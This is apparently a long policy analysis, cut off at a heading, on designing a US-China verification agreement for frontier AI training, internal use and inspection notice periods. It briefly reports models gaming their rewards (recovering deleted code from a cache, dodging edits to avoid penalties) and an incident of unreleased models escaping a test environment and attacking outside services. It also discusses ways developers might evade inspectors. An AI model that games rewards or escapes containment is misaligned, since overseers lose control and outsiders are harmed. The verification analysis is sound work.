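The low figure comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose computing use is unusually well documented. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the larger reasoning model's own post-training took about 97,000 of 1.2 million chip-hours, or 8%. This excludes a fine-tuning stage that the model shared with another version. Composer 1.5, a coding model from the company Cursor, is at the other extreme. Its post-training used more compute than the pre-training of its base model, according to the marketing firm Digital Applied.

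*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports controlled experiments, at very small scale, that divided fixed budgets between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. But for larger models, the chance of solving a problem in at least one of 16 attempts barely changed with more reinforcement learning, and sometimes fell. These results give reason to expect the share to vary, but they don't establish a figure for frontier models.

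The evidence that post-training adds capability is stronger. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of gains entirely to post-training. Lambert (2026) says in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to the main source of frontier progress in about the same time. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning added 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning tests over the previous stage.

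Safety behaviour has been measured less. Lambert's November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, quotes OpenAI's statement that post-training improved GPT-4's factuality. Post-training can also introduce faults. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that, while training Composer 2.5, engineers found the model recovering deleted code from a leftover cache file instead of working out the solution. Inspectors who saw only the pre-trained model could not have observed this.

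Pre-training is still important. An attempt at a long task may yield only a single score, so reinforcement learning can use a great deal of compute while teaching the model relatively little per operation. The clause needs to cover both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

On the reference run, a clause limited to pre-training would end inspections on day 120, after 288 million chip-hours. Over the next 60 days, the developer could use up to 144 million more chip-hours, a third of the total, without inspectors. Most of the agreed safety training would take place in that period. A test on day 120 of whether the model refuses harmful requests would therefore mean almost nothing, and a test of its skill at long tasks would probably give too low a score. Measuring the omitted period in FLOP would understate its importance, because at 10% utilisation the 60 days come to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP,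 or 11% of the combined total.

A developer could also deliberately enlarge the part of training that inspections don't cover. Companies already trade off compute between pre-training, post-training and running finished models, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If only pre-training were inspected, the developer would have another reason to move compute away from it.

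### When a run begins and ends

Some models continue to be trained after release, with no set end date. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters, tests the result and puts it into service. Ending coverage at release would leave up to four or five new versions a day uninspected, while extending it until training stops might mean inspecting indefinitely.

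A quiet period gives a workable end point:

A covered run begins with the first computation that changes the model's parameters and ends after 90 consecutive days without a further change. If training continues for more than 12 months, the developer submits a new declaration every 90 days and carries the compute total forward.

In the reference run, post-training stops on day 180, so the run would end on day 270, when the developer releases the model. A separate term covers whether inspectors may also watch the company use the finished model between those dates.

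The first checkpoint would reveal a false start date. A model with random parameters predicts text no better than chance, so a first checkpoint that already writes fluently must have had earlier training. Inspectors could detect a false end date by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes that are calculated from a model's parameters and change whenever the parameters do. If the fingerprint of the model in service doesn't match that of the declared final checkpoint, training has continued.

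### Adding up linked runs, synthetic data and distillation

Suppose the model in the first example, with 100 billion parameters and 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, goes through reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each token the model generates in its attempts: two to generate the token and six to learn from it. Generating 2 trillion tokens raises the total to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A later round of 3 trillion tokens raises it to 10^25, the trigger proposed above, although no single stage reaches it.

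The clause should explicitly count generation, because a developer might leave it out if the definition refers only to optimising parameters. Generation took 87% of the energy used in post-training Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. The Olmo developers also used about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate synthetic data on a separate supercomputer. Its chips were of a different type, so those hours aren't directly comparable with hours at the training site, but inspectors who checked only the training site would miss this work.

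> A model's compute includes all operations, at any site and by any developer, used to train it, to train any earlier model whose parameters it started from, and to generate or score data made for its training. An earlier model's compute does not count if the new model's further training uses less than 10^23 FLOP in any 12-month period.

When several models use the same synthetic data, the full amount should count towards each model. Otherwise, a developer could reduce the amount counted towards each by training extra models. The exemption protects small firms that lightly adapt a large open model. It allows about 70,000 H100-hours a year at 40% utilisation.

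Counting earlier models creates a problem when they come from another country. Cursor, an American company, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor would need a pre-training figure that only Moonshot can confirm. The parties could exchange such figures through the inspectorate and treat the base model as above the trigger if no figure is available.

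In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Counting all the compute behind the original model would bring in every small model that learned from a large one. Ignoring it would let a developer acquire much of a frontier model's ability cheaply. According to a disclosure by Anthropic that Denain and Wu cite, the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A separate duty to declare seems better than adding the original model's compute:

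> A developer that knowingly trains a model on more than 1 billion tokens generated by a covered model declares that training, whatever its size.

MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would exceed this limit if they averaged 77 tokens each. The word "knowingly" matters because ordinary web data now contains a lot of AI-generated text, but it also makes violations hard to prove. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, often identified itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because web text could explain it. Records of bulk queries at the original developer would be better evidence. For undeclared synthetic data or linked runs, the main sign would be chip-hours not accounted for in the site's register.

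### Experiments before the main run

Most development compute goes to work other than the final run. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of Olmo 3's chip-hours, excluding data generation. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of FLOP.

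At Olmo's ratio, the reference run's 432 million chip-hours would come with about 2 billion chip-hours of development work. Inspecting all of that would cost too much and expose ideas that the developer had not yet used. Leaving it out altogether would give the developer an easy label for a hidden run. A register is a reasonable middle course:

The developer registers the dates, site and chip-hours of every training computation above 10^22 FLOP or 7,000 H100-equivalent-hours, and reports smaller computations as a monthly total. Computations that pass parameters from one to another count as a single run. Inspectors may examine a sample of the entries.

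Experiments that share only lessons would still count as separate runs. A disguised run would appear as a chain of "experiments", each starting from the previous one's checkpoint, or as a monthly total too large for the small jobs listed. A register with very few experiments would also be suspicious, because a developer that trained a frontier model probably ran the rest somewhere else.

### Updates to an inspected model

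If inspection of a base model cleared all its descendants, inspectors who had approved GPT-4o would have had no right to examine o1, o3 or GPT-5. But a full inspection after every update is impossible when updates arrive every few hours. The MIRI draft deals with a similar problem during training by having its technical body approve a set of small changes in advance, which the developer then reports as it makes them. After a run has ended, the clause could combine a limit on compute with a limit on changes in behaviour:

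An update reopens inspection if total training since the last inspection exceeds 10^24 FLOP or 700,000 H100-equivalent-hours, or if a result on an agreed test changes by more than the agreed margin. The developer reports all other updates monthly.

Compute alone would be a poor test of which runs to cover, since a small update can change important behaviour. Jackson and colleagues report that during live training, Cursor's model Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise code that the model never wrote. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward. An inspectorate could look for the same kind of drift by repeating its tests on the deployed version, on days not announced to the developer.

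### The case for a narrower scope

A drafter could reasonably object that this coverage is too broad. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months, so that verification does not intrude on smaller projects. They warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Low thresholds would also cover developers whom no one has counted. Epoch AI says that, for a threshold such as 10^23 FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

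These are good reasons for a high trigger, but weaker reasons to stop inspecting at the end of pre-training. With a trigger of 10^25 FLOP, small developers would mostly stay outside the agreement, apart from the duty to declare distillation and the capability backstop. For a developer already under inspection, following post-training on the reference run extends the inspection from 120 days to 180. The extra time covers the stage in which the developer does most of the safety training that the other party wants to verify.

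Secrecy is the more serious objection to covering post-training. Post-training methods are a large part of a leading developer's advantage, and rivals can learn less about them from published research than they would like. A developer might accept inspectors throughout pre-training and still refuse to show them how it designs rewards. The scope clause can give inspectors the right to follow post-training without settling that dispute, because they can confirm dates, chip-hours and test results without reading the reward code. If the developer refuses even that, the parties should not describe the agreement as verifying safety training.

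## Whether models in internal use are covered

The reference run leaves 90 days between the end of post-training and release, during which the developer already has its best model in internal use. The parameters no longer change in that time, so inspectors with a right to inspect training have little to do, and a right that begins at release does not yet apply.

### What developers do with unreleased models

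Besides ordinary office work, an unreleased model writes training code, designs and runs experiments, and produces or grades training data for its successor.

*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that the Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months as a result. These figures and statements are OpenAI's own, about its own product, and an agent-workday measures how much work the agents did, not how useful it was.

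Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company posted them on October 6, which let outsiders judge the results.

Unreleased models have also affected people outside the company. In July 2026, according to IFP, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment together, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less complex incidents. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited the opinions of more than two dozen sources with unusually good access, who believed that human control was falling dangerously far behind the models'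 abilities.

It is less clear that internal use is speeding up AI progress as a whole. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a steeper trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Companies also rarely publish how long they use a model internally before releasing it.

### What domestic laws reach

Existing laws differ on whether they cover internal use. None of the four instruments below gives officials a right to enter a developer's premises to see it.

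| Instrument | Does internal use trigger a duty? | Right of entry |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Generally no. The main duties begin when the developer places a model on the market | None in the rules on general-purpose models, though the Commission can request documents and access to a model for evaluation |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly. Signatories assess serious risks during development, but the full model report is due at release | None |
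| California's SB 53 | Yes. Large developers cover internal use in their risk frameworks and send the state summaries of their assessments | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on lines close to California's, from 1 January 2027 | None |

The EU Act's preamble excludes a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The developer must still notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may therefore learn of a model before its release without learning how the developer is using it.

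SB 53 goes further, but it requires a large developer to send its summaries only every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. In the reference run, internal use could begin just after one summary and end in a public release before the next. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI do not apply to companies that use the technology without offering it to the public in China. An agreement between the two countries would therefore have to create the right to inspect internal use, and both would probably need new domestic law to carry it out.

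### Notification, test reports and logs

The clause first needs a boundary between training and use. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that inference, or running a model, may itself form part of a training programme inside the lab, as it does in reinforcement learning. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a workable line, under which safety testing and further training of the same parameters do not count as internal use. Adapted to this agreement:

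> Internal use begins when the developer first uses any checkpoint of a covered run for a purpose other than testing that checkpoint or continuing its training.

The words "any checkpoint" are necessary because a developer can start using a model long before its training ends. Using it to produce data for a different model would count as internal use.

**Notification** is the least intrusive option. The developer tells the inspectorate within, say, 24 hours that internal use has begun and supplies the checkpoint's fingerprint. This takes almost no effort, but a rival learns that a new model is ready. A developer could evade the requirement by describing ordinary work as testing. The likely sign would be "tests" that use far more computing than earlier models' tests did, or that produce code for the company's products.

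**A test report before internal use** gives inspectors something to check while they can still affect the outcome. In annawang's scheme, staff may not use a checkpoint until a fixed number of days after the developer files its fingerprint with an auditor. The wait starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have faults that short tests miss, such as those that appear only over long tasks or when many copies work together. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. Training of later checkpoints could continue during the wait, because pausing it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints.

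Others have proposed longer waits for a narrower activity. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days first. According to annawang's summary, the earlier *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes a proposal to limit AI research to models trained at least nine months before.

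Patel's condition would expose a model to far more testers than any inspectorate could hire. But it would also let rivals train on the model's outputs, and it would push developers to release models their own staff have doubts about. A plain waiting period is safer for an inspection agreement.

**Standing access to usage logs** is the most intrusive option, and the only one that shows what the model was used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a log that would record the user, model, time, chip-hours and amount of text processed for each internal use. It would also record whether the output fed into training and identify any AI research jobs the model launched. The company would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen designed this for American companies, which would find it easier to admit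 outside auditors than to admit officials of a rival state. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

A waiting period depends on checks of this kind. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says an auditor would need to establish that no internal job is running a restricted model, that the company is not disguising internal work as customer traffic, and that no computing is missing from the accounts. The auditor would also have to rule out the company doing its research on another firm's public model. If the parties agree to a waiting period but inspectors receive only a notification, the parties are relying on the developer's word.

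### Checking which model the chips run

A periodic check that declared chips serve only approved models falls between the test report and full logs. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, gives a typical claim: the model that a company uses for internal AI research is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. An inspectorate could test this claim as follows.

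1. The developer files fingerprints of the approved model's parameters and of the software that runs it.
2. Devices on every cable into and out of the data centre compute fingerprints of the traffic, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose. The inspectorate keeps the fingerprints and the developer keeps the data.
3. Inspectors later choose a random sample. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the stored fingerprints.
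4. The facility runs the approved model on the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs.

The last step used to look difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and these small differences can change a model's answer. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced outputs exactly across several types of Nvidia chip by imitating the original hardware in software, without slowing the original computation. Cankaya used two openly available programs for running models, so a developer's private software would need its own tests.

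Sampling keeps the number of checks small. If an unapproved model produced 3% of the recorded outputs, 100 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.97^100). But this holds only if the devices recorded everything. A hidden training run inside the building might send out very little traffic, which sampling would miss. Inspectors would also need power readings or some other way to show that the approved work accounts for nearly all the chips' time.

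Cryptography may remove the need for a secure facility. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. However, a proof about one response does not show what the other chips were doing.

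Most of these methods are still at the research or pilot stage. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss them and related techniques. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of the meeting, describes a recurring focus on making them work under real-world constraints. Amodo is building a pilot of the recomputation method on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, with a government-funded team that tries to defeat the methods and publishes the failures.

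A rack holds a few dozen such chips, whereas the reference cluster would fill well over a thousand racks. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around both on-chip features and external devices until research had progressed substantially. An inspectorate could probably use today's methods to check a cooperative developer, but it should not yet rely on them when a government is helping the developer cheat, which is the case rivals write agreements to guard against.

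### Verifying inference only, or training too

Researchers disagree about how much verification effort should go into inference. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as showing that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Training verification shows that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a FLOP limit. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later.

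The argument for that order is partly technical. An inspector can recompute a response from the model and a fairly short input, whereas a training step depends on all the steps before it. There is also a political argument, which David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, makes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. The tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inference verification would let them reopen to serve customers, which would make a pause less costly and so perhaps more likely.

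Lui accepts that inference verification is useful but warns against staking most technical and political effort on it. There are two good reasons for that caution. First, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes would probably do little to slow training, although stronger versions may be feasible. Second, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) dispute the premise that training is too hard to verify. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, they argue that a developer could prove facts about a frontier training run without revealing its secrets, although recent analyses call such proofs impractical at that scale.

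A training check would also need to cover more than totals. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, expects that a model's total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would reveal too little to stop covert development, and it favours evidence about individual computations. That is also a fair criticism of aggregate disclosures if they are meant to catch a state developing models covertly, not only to keep companies honest.

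Which side is right depends on the kind of agreement. Under a ban on large runs, inference-only verification would cover much of what the inspectorate must check, because large clusters could lawfully do little except serve existing models. It would cover much less where large runs are legal, because an approved model that designs its successor is performing inference, as it does when it answers a customer, and would pass every check of model identity. Parties that care about this use need the logs, or at least the part that links the model to new training.

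### The objection from ordinary business

A developer can reasonably object that using its own software internally is ordinary business. It hasn't sold the model, and the public doesn't depend on it. The usage records would show a rival what the company's researchers are trying, which experiments failed and what products are coming. Sottiaux's remark supports the objection, because if early use of a model is a company's biggest advantage, a rule that delays or exposes that use takes away some of that advantage. A delay would also keep the model from staff who would use it to find security holes or improve safety.

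The July incident is the best evidence that internal use can affect outsiders, since Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer for the models that attacked it. IFP raises the more speculative concern that, if AI research speeds up inside one company, a widening gap between its internal and public models could give it a great deal of economic power, or an advantage in areas such as hacking. A rival government would have the same concern about the other country's companies. California has already decided that internal use can create risks the state should be told about.

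The secrecy objection is harder to answer, especially for logs. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a model's parameters. Amodo proposes that the parties define a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check, while the developer withholds parameters, training data and customer data. This works for checking that a particular model is running, but much less well for logs, because evidence of what a model was used for is close to what the developer wants to keep secret. The parties could limit inspectors to the log entries that feed another covered run and keep the rest closed unless a specific question arises.

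### The 90 days of the reference run

Suppose the developer finishes post-training and files the final fingerprint on day 180, with a release planned for day 270. The proposed waiting periods would have very different effects on that release.

| Rule | First day the model may help build its successor | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| No wait, notification only | 180 | 90 |
| 10 days | 190 | 80 |
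| 60 days | 240 | 30 |
| 90 days | 270 | 0 |
| 90 days of public availability | 360, or 270 if the developer releases on day 180 | none |
| Nine months after training | about 450 | none |

A 10-day wait shortens the developer's period of internal use by about a ninth and gives inspectors time to repeat a few agreed tests. A 90-day wait removes the head start. The developer might respond by using an earlier checkpoint, so each checkpoint needs its own fingerprint and wait.

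Over ninety days, or about 64 working days, a developer with 1,000 research staff would use nearly 200,000 agent-workdays at OpenAI's August rate. If all 100,000 chips stayed on, they would supply 216 million chip-hours. About 3% of that, or 7 million chip-hours, would be enough for a new covered run, and a 6% error in the usage logs would amount to 13 million chip-hours. Even well-audited logs could therefore miss a covered run hidden during internal use, so inspectors would still need the site's chip-hour register and their own power readings.

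For an agreement signed soon, the best combination is probably notification, a test report with a 10-day wait, checks of model identity on random days, and access to only those log entries that feed another covered run. The developer would probably start pre-training the successor on most of the cluster well before day 270. Inspectors would then already have access to the site for the new run, and the internal-use clause would let them ask which model had written that run's code and data.

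## Notice periods, unscheduled inspections and refused access

The parties must decide how much notice a developer gets before inspectors arrive. No single notice period suits every case, because a developer needs notice for different reasons when it plans a run, hosts a routine visit or answers an accusation, and it can misuse that notice in different ways.

### Four clocks

| Clock | Suggested range | Case for a longer period | Case for a shorter period |
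|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration before a covered run starts | 14 to 30 days | Inspectors need time to count chips and install equipment | Developers change plans late, and a rival learns the schedule |
| Notice of a scheduled visit | 3 to 14 days | The right engineers can attend, and the host can put away unrelated secrets | The developer has less time to stage the site |
| Notice of a short-notice visit to a declared site | 2 to 24 hours | The host must find escorts and may need a warrant | The developer can swap one computation for another in minutes |
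| Entry after a challenge | 24 to 72 hours | The host government may know little about the site | Chips and records can leave |

These ranges are judgments, since no inspectorate has yet tried any of them on a data centre.

The notice period for declaring a run is the easiest of the four to set, because a developer plans a run like the reference run long before it starts. Thirty days' notice would let inspectors compare the plan with the chip register and agree in advance on how to protect secrets. Smaller runs change more often, so 14 days may be enough for them. A job may also grow past the trigger unexpectedly. The reference cluster would reach the proposed trigger in about three days, so the developer should have to declare such a job within 24 hours of realising how large it will be. Inspectors could probably detect a late declaration from a rise in the site's power use before the declared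 start date.

The MIRI draft (Scher et al.) requires a report before any monitored run starts but doesn't specify how many days before. Instead, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. This suits a ban, under which a large run is presumed dangerous. In an agreement that permits large runs, it would let one country hold up the other's leading developer indefinitely. A better rule for such an agreement is to let the run begin on the declared date unless the inspectorate has shown that the declaration is incomplete.

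A week's notice is reasonable for scheduled visits, which don't depend on surprise. Inspectors come to recount chips, service recording devices or watch a test, and they get more from the visit if the people who run the cluster are present.

The last two clocks are harder, because inspectors use them when they suspect that a declaration is false.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed public timetable for a challenge inspection. Any party may demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The table shows the hours since the host received notice, based on the deadlines in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, if inspectors arrive after the minimum 12 hours' notice and the host uses all the time it is allowed. The last column shows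 how much work the reference cluster could do in that time.

| Latest hour | Event | FLOP completed since notice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors reach the point of entry, usually an airport | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 24 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the perimeter | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 120 | Inspectors enter the site | 1.7 × 10^25 |

The inspection may last at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Most declared facilities have a much shorter wait for entry. The host must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival in the country. A briefing may then take up to three hours, and the inspectors enter by hour 39.

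Most of the five-day wait at an undeclared site comes from arguments about where the site ends. If the host rejects the requested perimeter, it may propose a larger one that encloses the original, and the two sides have 72 hours at the site to agree. If they don't, the host's perimeter becomes final, although inspectors still have a right of access inside the perimeter they requested. An AI agreement could save most of this time by settling perimeters for declared sites in advance. For undeclared sites, inspectors could name a building together with any other building on the same high-speed network, since a fence is a poor guide to how far a training run extends.

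Chemical inspectors can accept some delay partly because they can look for residues. Once they reach the perimeter, they may take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water. Under the convention, they also watch vehicles leaving the site, but departing staff and their private cars are exempt from inspection. That limit is sensible when the contraband is tonnes of chemicals, but an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a pocket-sized drive.

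### New START and the Iran deal

New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed inspections of declared bases. The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice before its team arrived at the point of entry, and named the base only after the team had landed. The host therefore knew an inspection was coming but not which base to prepare. Withholding the site's name in this way would work well for AI inspections in a country with many declared data centres, but would add little in a country with only two or three.

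The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed far more time. Its access procedure is in an annex to the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016). If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear activity at a location, it first gave Iran its reasons and asked for an explanation. If the explanation did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way to settle the matter. The two sides had 14 days from the request to reach an arrangement. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the parties had 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by the votes of five of its eight members. Iran then had 3 days to carry it out, for a total of 24 days. *Joint Commission*, a text from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required the commission to meet within 3 calendar days of a request in such cases.

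The delay could be longer than the familiar figure of 24 days, because the annex sets no deadline for the exchange of explanations that comes first. A host could postpone the start of the 24 days by giving a partial reply to each question. Even without that extra delay, the reference cluster would complete 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 24 days, a fifth of its pre-training run. The procedure was easier to defend for uranium because uranium leaves lasting traces.

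### The 24-hour rule in the MIRI draft

Under Article X of the MIRI draft, a party with credible information about dangerous AI activities may request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approves, the host must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, the site may be kept under surveillance, and officials from a party may inspect people and vehicles that leave. Both the inspected party and the requesting party must have approved the inspectors. Each party can receive at most 20 challenges a year.

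*Article X* in the earlier text, on the If Anyone Builds It website, has the same 24-hour period and 20 challenges, but it lets a majority of the council approve an inspection, while the November version requires consensus. With only the United States and China on the council, either country can block an inspection of its own territory under both rules, because a majority would also need both votes. The difference matters only if other states join.

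The 24 hours also start only when the council makes its decision, and the draft sets no deadline for that. A party that first uses the separate procedure for raising concerns waits up to 36 hours for an acknowledgement and up to 5 days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days, and shortened the limit because digital developments spread quickly. Such a party could therefore wait 5 days for an explanation, then an unlimited time for the council's decision, and then the 24 hours.

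Inspectors might struggle to use a 24-hour right. The draft suggests that every large chip cluster should be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. A flight from Beijing to Washington takes about 14 hours, so a team from the rival capital could arrive after the deadline even if the host caused no delay. Watching the exits is harder, because somebody has to be at the gate from the first hour. The draft does not specify which party's officials will do this. Unless the inspectorate keeps people in the host country, the first watchers will be the host's own police. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host keeps this first watch, logging departing vehicles and handing over the records when the team arrives.

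### What a developer can remove in a day

Moving a large cluster in 24 hours is nearly impossible. At eight chips to a server, the reference cluster fills 12,500 servers, so staff would have to unplug and load nearly nine a minute in view of satellites watching the site. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips has only 125 servers, which a crew could remove in an afternoon. A 24-hour deadline is therefore short enough to guard against hardware removal at large sites but too long at small ones, where watching the gates matters more than the exact deadline.

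Data moves much faster. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, makes a checkpoint of 4 terabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, an ordinary speed for a single data-centre connection, carries it in:

(4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ (4 × 10^11 bits per second) = 80 seconds

The same link could carry 1,080 such checkpoints in 24 hours, or 90 in two hours. A file that also included the data needed to resume training might be eight times as large and take about 11 minutes to transfer. Deleting the original doesn't require the link. Cutting the notice period from a day to two hours would therefore make almost no difference to what a dishonest developer could copy and erase.

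This matters more at declared sites, where the chips are supposed to be present and inspectors depend on records that the developer can destroy. At an undeclared site, the chips themselves may be the violation, and inspectors who find them don't need the model to prove it.

Short notice is still useful at a declared site, because it is harder to forge a set of records than to delete one. A convincing forgery has to agree with the power readings, with the chip-hour register and with any fingerprints of checkpoints that the developer filed earlier. A developer with two weeks' warning could try. With a few hours, it would more likely leave gaps, and gaps are evidence if the agreement already requires the developer to keep the records. The notice clause should therefore start a freeze as well as a countdown:

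> Once the host receives notice of a short-notice visit or a challenge, the developer deletes no records from the site and copies no model parameters out of it. Recording devices stay on. The host confirms within one hour that the operator has received this order. The developer may continue to serve customers.

Breaking the freeze would itself be a violation, whatever the missing files contained. Inspectors could detect a breach by comparing what they find with the fingerprints on file, or with data from recorders on the outgoing cables. An undeclared site has neither, so the freeze would be hard to enforce there, and inspectors would have to rely on evidence from the chips, the electricity bills and the staff.

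Negotiators can trade longer notice for better records. If tamper-evident recorders are running and the developer has been filing fingerprints throughout the run, inspectors lose little by accepting 24 hours' notice instead of two hours'. A host that refuses the recorders should expect to be asked to accept inspections with almost no notice, and even that would protect the evidence poorly.

The MIRI draft requires developers to give 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips. The Coalition Technical Body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. The long notice makes sense because moving chips is slow, expensive and rarely urgent, and because it makes any unannounced shipment of servers suspicious. An agreement that permits large runs could keep the 14 days for bulk moves and let developers report routine replacements of faulty servers once a month. Otherwise a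 cluster of 100,000 chips would generate notices constantly, and inspectors would soon stop reading them.

### How many inspections a year

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections of doubtful events. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept to limit the spying that inspections would allow. The talks on a full ban failed, partly for other reasons, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

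Daley applies the lesson to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size. Each extra inspection would give more assurance but also reveal more secrets, and better tools for analysing what inspectors collect would increase both effects. This is a good reason to doubt that research on verification will ever determine the right quota of inspections. Engineers can estimate how likely a given number of visits is to catch a violation, but the parties still have to decide what likelihood is enough.

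Suppose intelligence agencies consider 200 sites in a country equally suspicious, and one of them hosts a secret run. Twenty challenge inspections at different sites would have a 10% chance of finding it. If better intelligence cut the list to 40 sites, the same 20 inspections would have a 50% chance. The chance of detection depends as much on the size of the list as on the quota, so a party with good satellites and informants can accept a lower quota than one without them.

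Later nuclear treaties set quotas in the range that the MIRI draft proposes. START I, signed in 1991, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START allowed 18, ten of one type and eight of another. The reduction was smaller than it looks because Russia had fewer sites left to inspect, and an inspection of the first type gathered information that had previously required two visits. A drafter who compares quotas should therefore check what each visit includes, since twenty visits that each cover one hall may be worth less than ten that each cover a campus and its records.

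Quotas also create a timing problem. If a country has received its twentieth challenge by October, it knows that nobody can send another before January, and the reference cluster could finish more than half of its pre-training in that time. Counting over a rolling 12 months would stop all quotas from resetting on the same known day, but a host could still see when its quota had run out. Separate quotas for declared and undeclared sites would prevent a party from using up its rival's right to search for hidden clusters by provoking disputes at known ones.

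### Why states do not use the right to challenge

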